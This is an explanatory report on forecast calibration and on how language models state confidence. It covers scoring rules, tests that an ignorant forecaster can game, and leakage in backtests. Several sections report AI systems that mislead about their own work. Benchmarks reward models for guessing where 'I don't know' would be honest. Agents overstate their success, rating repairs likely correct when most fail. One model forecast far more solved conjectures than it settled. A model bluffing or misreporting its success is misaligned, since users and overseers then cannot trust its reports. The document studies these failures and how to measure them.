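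The guarantee has two conditions. First, nobody who controls the outcome may see the forecast beforehand. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that an agent who sees it can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, as in the table of floods above. Second, the forecaster must learn each outcome before making the next forecast. An AI system that answers 300 questions in one sitting can't use this procedure, although it can still be calibrated if it knows the base rate and gives that as its forecast for every question.

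### What remains in a few hundred predictions

Dawid's theorem and that of Foster and Vohra concern infinite sequences. Hart's version also holds for finite ones. It guarantees an expected error of at most 1/N after N³ days, and a refinement reduces the number of days somewhat. With the refinement, guaranteeing an expected error of at most 10 percentage points takes 760 days, and guaranteeing at most 14 points takes 273. Forecaster C's error was also 14 points, so the guarantee is weak against a hostile opponent when the record covers only a few hundred days.

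Mathematicians are still working out how fast the error can fall. Hart's bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3) over T days, and he cites a proof by Qiao and Valiant that no method can guarantee a rate better than about T^(−0.472). A later proof showed that Hart's rate could be improved but didn't give a figure. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) addresses the gap between the two rates. These rates describe very long records and are of little use for judging 300 predictions.

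An ignorant forecaster does far better than the worst case when floods occur at a stable rate instead of being chosen by an adversary. If each day independently has a 20% chance of a flood, a forecaster who always says 20% will typically be only about 2 percentage points off the observed frequency after 300 days. A forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can soon estimate it by counting floods. Good calibration over a few hundred predictions is therefore no evidence, by itself, that a system knows anything about the individual cases.

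### Stricter tests

The town could check calibration separately on parts of the record, such as the days that follow a flood. Foster and Vohra's survey of this research, *Calibration* (2011), gives an example of what such checks can catch. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But it fails a check on the days that follow two dry ones, because those days are always wet.

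A forecaster that starts with no knowledge can pass even a long list of checks. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomized procedure can pass, in the long run, every check of this kind that a computer could carry out. But each extra check requires more of the forecaster. To pass the check on days after two dry ones, it must eventually give wet weather a probability near 100% on those days, so it has to learn the pattern from the outcomes.

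*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the result from calibration to tests of any form. It assumes that the test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. It also assumes that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever process generates the outcomes. Under these assumptions, some randomized procedure passes with at least 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes. As before, the forecaster could pass against any known process by stating its probabilities, so by the minimax theorem one randomized strategy passes against all of them.

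A one-day test shows how much the last assumption restricts the tester. If the true chance of a flood is 20%, the tester can't fail an honest forecaster whenever a flood occurs, because that would happen too often. The tester can fail a forecaster only for giving a chance of 5% or less to a flood that happens, or 95% or more to one that doesn't, so anyone who says 50% passes.

Foster and Vohra argue that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests. If each of those tests would pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, the random choice would too. Setting a pass mark on a proper scoring rule doesn't work either, because the tester would have to know beforehand how unpredictable the river is.

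Later results removed the time limit. Shmaya proved in 2008 that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any mathematically definable test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, provided that the test would pass a forecaster who gave the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that there are tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but these must use predictions contingent on data not yet observed, so the tester needs to know what the forecaster would have said had events gone differently. Foster and Vohra note that one test of this kind can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

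### Restricting the process or the forecaster

A tester can do better by assuming something about the river. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information, and construct a test that passes correct forecasts and that an ignorant forecaster can't game. That assumption is wrong for a river where storms make floods cluster. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, assume only that the process can be learned from data. The forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester checks that prediction. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the tester probabilities of her own to compare with the forecaster's. His test rejects informed forecasters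 in cases where she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself. None of the three tests is guaranteed to pass every correct forecaster, so one who understands an unusual river may fail.

A test can also be made too computationally demanding for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its possible factors, and fails a forecaster who didn't give correct factorizations a high probability. To pass without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The calibration test lacks this protection, because randomizing between two neighbouring forecasts takes only simple arithmetic. Foster and Vohra conclude more generally that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

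### Resolution and comparison with a rival

Requiring resolution as well as calibration would rule out a constant forecast such as A's. But the river might be hard to predict, so the town would still have to decide how much resolution to require. It could use a second forecaster's record on the same days as a standard.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved in *Comparative testing of experts* that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, with any desired certainty, within a fixed number of days. The test needs no prior knowledge of the process and no hypothetical predictions. It is closely related to a likelihood ratio, which multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to each day's outcome, then divides one forecaster's product by the other's. Over the winter, B gave the observed sequence of floods and dry days about 39,000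 times the probability that A did. If A's 20% had been the true chance every day, a rival without advance knowledge of the outcomes would have had at most a 1 in 39,000 chance of gaining so large a lead.

Comparing two forecasters can expose ignorance that a test of one would miss. When tested alone, an ignorant forecaster can base its forecasts on an average of all the ways the river might behave. That average is itself a way the river might behave, so a test that must pass anyone who forecasts the true probabilities must also pass this forecaster. A rival who knows how the river actually behaves will make better forecasts.

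In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Feinberg and Stewart get a similar result by grouping days by both forecasts and checking each forecaster's calibration within each group. On the 20 days when A said 20% and B said 60%, the river flooded 60% of the time, so A fails this check and B passes.

The guarantee weakens when neither forecaster knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test meant to select one who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart describe a test that ignorant forecasters cannot all pass at once, but some informed forecasters fail it. In practice, the significance of a win depends on how good the rival is. B's lead over A shows little more than that B can tell some days from others. Against a strong rival, an average advantage of 0.01 in the logarithmic score would take 300 days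 to produce a likelihood ratio of 20.

The forecaster must also work without seeing the rival's forecasts. Hart describes a method, which he and Foster call "calibeating", that is guaranteed in the long run to improve on another forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error. Anyone who saw C's forecasts and counted the floods could learn to recalibrate them and eventually beat C without knowing anything about the river. A better score than a competent rival's on the same questions is some evidence of knowledge, provided that the forecaster did not use the rival's forecasts.

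## How language models state confidence and how well it matches their accuracy

Scoring rules apply to probabilities, but a language model normally produces text, so checking its calibration first requires a number that represents its confidence. The four common ways to get this number can give very different results for the same answer.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. For longer answers, researchers often average the token probabilities. The result measures how likely the model was to write those words, which differs from how likely they are to be true. For example, a model that is sure of a date may still split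 its probability between "4 July" and "July 4th". The method also requires access to the probabilities, which are often unavailable for leading commercial models (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026).

When a language model is asked how confident it is, its reply is generated text like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how accurate those people tend to be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so the models had some information about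 their own errors that the stated percentages did not reflect.

Unless a model is asked to state its confidence as a number, readers can judge that confidence only from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so the lack of a hedge should give readers little reassurance.

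Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are the same, the confidence is 70%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Any one of them might have looked like knowledge, but the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. This method works with any model, but it takes several times as much computation and needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. It measures consistency, so a mistake that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 100%.

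The last method is to train a second model, called a classifier, to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Researchers train it on a collection of the first model's answers, each marked right or wrong. A version that takes less computation, called a probe, fits a simple formula to the numbers inside the first model, so researchers need access to those numbers. Both learn how often similar answers in the collection were right.

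*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these methods on answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63% of such questions correctly. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of calibration.

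| Source of confidence | ECE, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The token probabilities ranked the answers best but were almost as badly calibrated as the stated numbers. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its written reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 when it writes them out. The classifier was well calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on, but its calibration error more than tripled on other kinds.

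### Calibration before and after training on human feedback

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether an answer was true or false, and used the probability they assigned to "true" as the confidence. They also measured P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. According to Kaddour and colleagues' summary, the models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

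A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included two calibration charts for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The first shows that the model's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. The second shows that calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward.

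Kalai and colleagues attribute the good calibration to pretraining, which minimises the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the score, and training would tend to make that correction. Reinforcement learning replaces this score with another objective. In training on human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model gets a higher reward for sounding sure.

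The GPT-4 charts show the calibration of token probabilities, which can differ from that of stated confidence. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### Why tests reward guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a chance q of being right earns q points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it should guess even if q is 1%.

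Suppose a model is certain to get 60 questions right on a 100-question test and has a 20% chance on each of the rest. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 68 on average, and the 32 extra errors do not lower its score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a flawed answer. Developers who choose or train models by such scores will therefore favour guessing.

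Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the guesser's average falls from 68 to 36 while the other strategy still scores 60. With a threshold of 75% the cost is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't match their formula.) Their proposal is to add such thresholds to the tests developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would do little against many popular tests that reward bluffing.

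### Training with a proper scoring rule

A threshold checks only whether the model's confidence is above or below one value. Damani and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence q with every answer, and trained it on the reward

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to p² − (p − q)². For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, and it then earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

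The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would cause a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would receive 0.

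Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the penalty rule above. Multiplying the points in that rule by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half of their reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. After ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, the model's ECE was 0.37. Since it was wrong 37% of the time and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, it probably stated near certainty on every question. With the new reward, the ECE was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty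 in writing before giving a number reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On six other datasets, ordinary training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, whereas training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21, which is still a large average gap of 21 percentage points. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them could add up to more than 100%.

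### What recent models state

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The models chose an option and stated the probability that it was right, and each went through the questions three times. A model that chose at random and always said 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The researchers present these scores as a measure of calibration, but the Brier score also rewards resolution.

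The direction of the error depended on the model and the kind of question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and exact words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On those questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that. Extra reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

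### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent forecasts whether a whole series of actions will succeed. To test the forecast, researchers ask the agent for a probability of success, let it work, and check the result by a fixed procedure, such as running the repaired program. A model that reasons before answering could solve the whole task before giving its forecast, so for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in their single-step programming tests.

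Every model tested was overconfident on those 1,140 tasks, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In another experiment, each model could accept or decline a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The contracts were selected so that the model could fulfil about half, which meant that accepting all of them would break even on average. The models' choices were broadly rational given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some Claude models and GPT-4.5 became more selective after failing, and their profits rose.

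Doing part of the work didn't reliably improve the forecasts. On 500 longer programming tasks, the same researchers asked for a new forecast after each action, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. On 100 harder tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found instead that confidence usually fell as the work progressed, but it fell about as much when the model eventually succeeded as when it failed.

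Reviewing finished work didn't make the models' estimates more accurate either. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, copies of GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished repairs an average 73% chance of being correct when 35% were, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% were. All three models tested were slightly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success before the work than after it, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

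Agreement between different models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They asked the agents to state their confidence after each task on two tests: GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web searches, files and calculation, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A user of such an agent may therefore know roughly how many tasks will fail without knowing which ones to check.

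Rabanser and colleagues also found that errors in a test can make an agent look overconfident. An agent that solves a task and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier work had identified mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and agents appeared markedly better calibrated without those tasks.

A recent model was extremely overconfident when it forecast its success in mathematical research. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast chance of success was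 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

The error is still miscalibration even though the model chose these problems itself, because a calibrated forecaster that gave problems an average probability of 62% would settle about 62% of them. Because of how the model chose the problems, the experiment didn't test forecasts below 50%. The forecasts were better at ranking the problems than at predicting the success rate, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The ranking result is based on few independent successes, because two of the nine settled problems shared one method and three others shared another.

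### Recalibration after the fact

If a model's errors follow a stable pattern, a conversion rule can correct them without changing the model, as the conversion table did for forecaster C. Two common rules use the log-odds of a forecast, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. For yes-or-no forecasts, temperature scaling divides L by a single number T, which moves every forecast towards 50% if T is above 1. Platt scaling replaces L with aL + b, so it can also move all the forecasts up or down. For both rules, an analyst chooses the numbers that give the best logarithmic score on settled predictions.

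Temperature scaling would not correct the mathematical forecasts. They were all at least 50%, while the success rate was 10%, and dividing the log-odds L by a positive number never moves a forecast across 50%. Platt scaling can correct them. Khaitan and colleagues published their results in five bands, and fitting Platt scaling to the band averages gives a = 1.46 and b = −3.14. A forecast of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which become 1.46 × 1.39 − 3.14 = −1.11, a probability of 25%.

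| Average forecast | Problems | Settled | Observed frequency | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 42 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 62.1% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 72.4% | 17 | 3 | 18% | 15% |
| 82.5% | 8 | 3 | 38% | 29% |
| 90.0% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 52% |

The correction lowers the ECE from 0.513 to about 0.025 and the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.087. These figures overstate how well the rule works, because they come from the same 87 problems used to set its two numbers. The last row is especially doubtful because it contains only one problem, which remained unsolved, and the rule lowers 90% to 52% by extending a trend from the lower bands.

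Recalibration cannot add resolution. Someone who gave every problem the same 10.3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.093, hardly worse than the corrected forecasts. The rule also leaves the AUROC at 0.714, because it changes the forecasts' values but not their order. Kaddour and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2-Codex show this more starkly. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of its reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, a lower error than with the instruction to look for bugs. But the AUROC of those reviews was only 0.58, so the corrected forecasts were little more informative than knowing that about a third of the repairs work.

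A single rule also misses errors that differ by subject and cancel out overall, like forecaster B's on rain days and snow days. An analyst can fit a separate rule for each subject, but only if each has enough settled predictions. The 87 conjectures included only nine successes, too few to divide by type of problem. A correction can go out of date when the model or the questions change.

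## What a prediction record needs before it counts as evidence

A Brier score is only as trustworthy as the prediction record used to calculate it. A company could make an unskilled flood-forecasting system look accurate by writing predictions after the event, deleting the misses or forecasting only in dry months. Even without such manipulation, a record can mislead if the system had access to the outcomes, if someone misjudged whether the predicted events happened, or if there are too few predictions to rule out luck.

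### Rules for keeping the record

Each prediction needs a time-stamp that the forecaster cannot alter. Without one, somebody could raise the forecast for 15 November from 40% to 70% after the river had risen. The time-stamp should include the hour, because the river peaked at 11:20 and a forecast made at ten that morning would have been much easier than one made the evening before. The town could have the system send every forecast to an outside body at six o'clock. It could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the text of the day's entry. Changing one character of the entry changes the code, so anyone can later check the entry against the code published that evening.

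A hash doesn't stop a forecaster from filing ten different forecasts and revealing only the best one. The record therefore has to include every prediction, and numbering the entries makes any gap visible. Suppose forecaster B had withheld its forecasts for the 20 winter days to which it gave a 60% chance of a flood, claiming to be down for maintenance. Its Brier score would have improved from 0.12 to 0.09, even though its remaining forecasts were all 10% and showed no ability to tell one day from another. The town can remove this incentive by scoring each missing forecast as if it had been the base rate, 20%, which would have worsened B's score to 0.152.

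The questions should be chosen by someone other than the forecaster, or by a fixed rule such as "every evening at six", so that the forecaster can't build its record on easy cases. An outsider's selection can still be unbalanced. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in one ForecastBench collection came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. A good average on such a collection may mostly reflect skill at one kind of question.

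The rule for settling a question should also cover missing data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 that language models wrote and later settled. A human expert rechecked 100 of them and found three that nobody could properly settle, because the sources named in the questions had not published the data. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted the data collection. The flood rule should likewise say which reading counts if the bridge gauge fails in a storm, because if the town decides afterwards, it can pick the reading that suits the forecast.

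The record must also identify the system that made each prediction, not just the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater that uses OpenAI's o3 model by default. On 64 live questions, it had a Brier score of 0.100 when it could search the news. Without search, its score was 0.361, which is worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. Each entry should give the model version, instructions, tools and number of runs behind the forecast, because changing any of them may change the system's performance.

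Finally, the record needs a comparison named in advance, so that nobody can choose one afterwards that the system happens to beat. The base rate is the minimum. Where a prediction market exists, its price is a harder test, because the system may have seen the price and copied it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by human experts, so it has an interest in the matter.) Alur and colleagues note that the best language model in ForecastBench's original study scored 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 scored by the prices alone, although the model had those prices. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the system improves on it.

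### How outcomes leak into a backtest

A live test can't be scored until the outcomes are known, whereas a backtest can produce hundreds of results in an afternoon. But a backtest is valid only if the system has no information that became available after the supposed forecast date. Information about outcomes can leak in through the choice of questions, search results and training data.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the first route with a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A system with information that it is being backtested in 2025 can therefore infer the answer without forecasting. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of inference. They propose using only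 questions for which a tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the backtest.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw. They can hint at their own answers, because news covers what happened far more than what didn't. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

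Many testers let a system search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the cutoff. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these date filters on 393 settled Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%.

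Some of the pages had changed since publication. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article revealed nothing later, but a list of related stories beside it included one about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. A page could also reveal the answer by what it left out, as when a timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war.

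El Lahib and colleagues then gave documents to a language model, gpt-oss-120b, and had it forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with the documents that leaked most. They had selected questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the difference measures how much leakage helps when it occurs. The average effect over all questions would be smaller.

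Paleka and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the cutoff. This solves only part of the problem, because a current search engine ranks the saved pages by what has since become important. When they searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, they got results about US politics, although the date became associated with politics only in 2021. They suggest using an older ranking method or a simple one based on word counts, though they accept that the search results may be much worse.

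Alur and colleagues audited their own system for leaks. They had a language model review the search results and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. They found real leaks in 16 of the 81 results it had flagged and in nine of the 421 it had passed. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked. Removing every flagged response raised the system's Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Both checks rely on the reviewing model's flags, so neither accounts for the leaks it missed, but the leaks it found had little effect on the score.

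Alur and colleagues got a very different result when they used gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model. It scored 0.1076 on 1,610 prediction-market questions, better than every other model they tested and the market prices, which scored 0.1106. They then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the event in question, and that these searches affected 57% of the questions. They call the score a "mirage". Evaluators therefore have to repeat a leakage audit for every model, even when the search tools stay the same.

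Training data are the hardest source of leakage to rule out. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but they mean it as guidance for users. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it gave none. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer, but few questions about those events will have been settled while the model is new.

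Even a small leak of information about the outcome can distort a score. If a system would have given a flood a 40% chance without the leak, a faint memory of the outcome might move its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%. If the flood happened, its squared error would be 0.09 instead of 0.36. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule that when leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). In this example w is one half, so the error falls by three quarters.

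The usual check for such leakage is to see whether a model scores better on events before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still failed the check, doing better on the earlier questions because a model legitimately knows more about the period just after its training ended than about later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish this advantage from leakage, however many questions there are.

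Zhang and Stadie's remedy requires outside information. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance at a known cutoff. This suggests leakage, because memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, while other knowledge should fade gradually with time. Another option is to compare the model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes and whose performance changes with time as the first model's would without leakage. To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document stating the outcome per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. Both the drop at the cutoff and the comparison between the copies revealed the planted leak.

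Among commercial models, they found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its documented cutoff, with 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other. Five other models showed no significant leakage against a matched comparison, but that test could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Leading systems often differ by 0.01 or less, so finding no leakage doesn't make a backtest safe for ranking them.

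Another approach looks for leaks in the model's stated reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits these reasons into individual claims and determines when each became known. This method can catch a leak only if the leaked information appears in the stated reasons, which don't always include what influenced the prediction.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that any published result would get worse without these flaws. They argue that nobody can tell, because shortcuts were available. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* likewise treats backtests as inconclusive evidence that AI systems match the best human forecasters. A live test prevents the outcome from leaking, as Epoch AI notes of ForecastBench, but a system can still copy the market.

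### Wrongly settled questions

A record can also be wrong about what happened. Bosse and colleagues rechecked a sample of 100 questions and found that the automated process had recorded two outcomes the wrong way round and settled two questions that it should have annulled. They estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Error rates depend heavily on the subject. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o settled 1,660 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It was right on 99.7% of the sports questions, but error rates can be much higher on questions such as how often a politician will say "steel mill" at a rally.

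Suppose that a share η of yes-or-no outcomes goes into the record the wrong way round. An event with a true probability p will then appear in the record with a frequency of

η + (1 − 2η)p.

If the clerk mislabels 5% of flood days and 5% of dry days (η = 5%), and floods occur on 3% of days, the record will show floods on 7.7% of days. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to understate the risk by more than half, and it would score better if it raised its forecasts to match the faulty record.

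The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to such mistakes. If a forecaster gives a flood a 0.1% chance and the clerk records a dry day as a flood, the forecaster loses 6.9 points, about as much as it would lose on ten forecasts of 50%. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect for questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 5% of outcomes are reversed, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities gets its best logarithmic score by never going below about 9% or above about 91%.

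Rechecking a random sample of outcomes at least measures the error rate. Bosse and colleagues did this, and their expert took an average of 13 minutes per question. The sample has to be random because a forecaster that disputes only its worst results will remove the mistakes that lowered its score and keep those that raised it. Corrections should appear beside the original entries so that readers can see what changed.

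### How many predictions are enough

The number of predictions needed depends on the size of the difference that the town wants to detect. Suppose that two systems forecast the same n questions, and that an analyst subtracts one system's squared error from the other's on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, chance moves their average by a typical amount of σ/√n, called the standard error. A conventional test counts the average as a real difference if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the systems are equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ (a "power" of 80%), δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

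n = (2.8σ/δ)².

With σ = 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score takes about 3,100 questions. With 300 questions, a true difference would have to be about 0.032 to have the same chance of detection. If the two systems make similar forecasts, σ is smaller and fewer questions are needed. With σ = 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 780.

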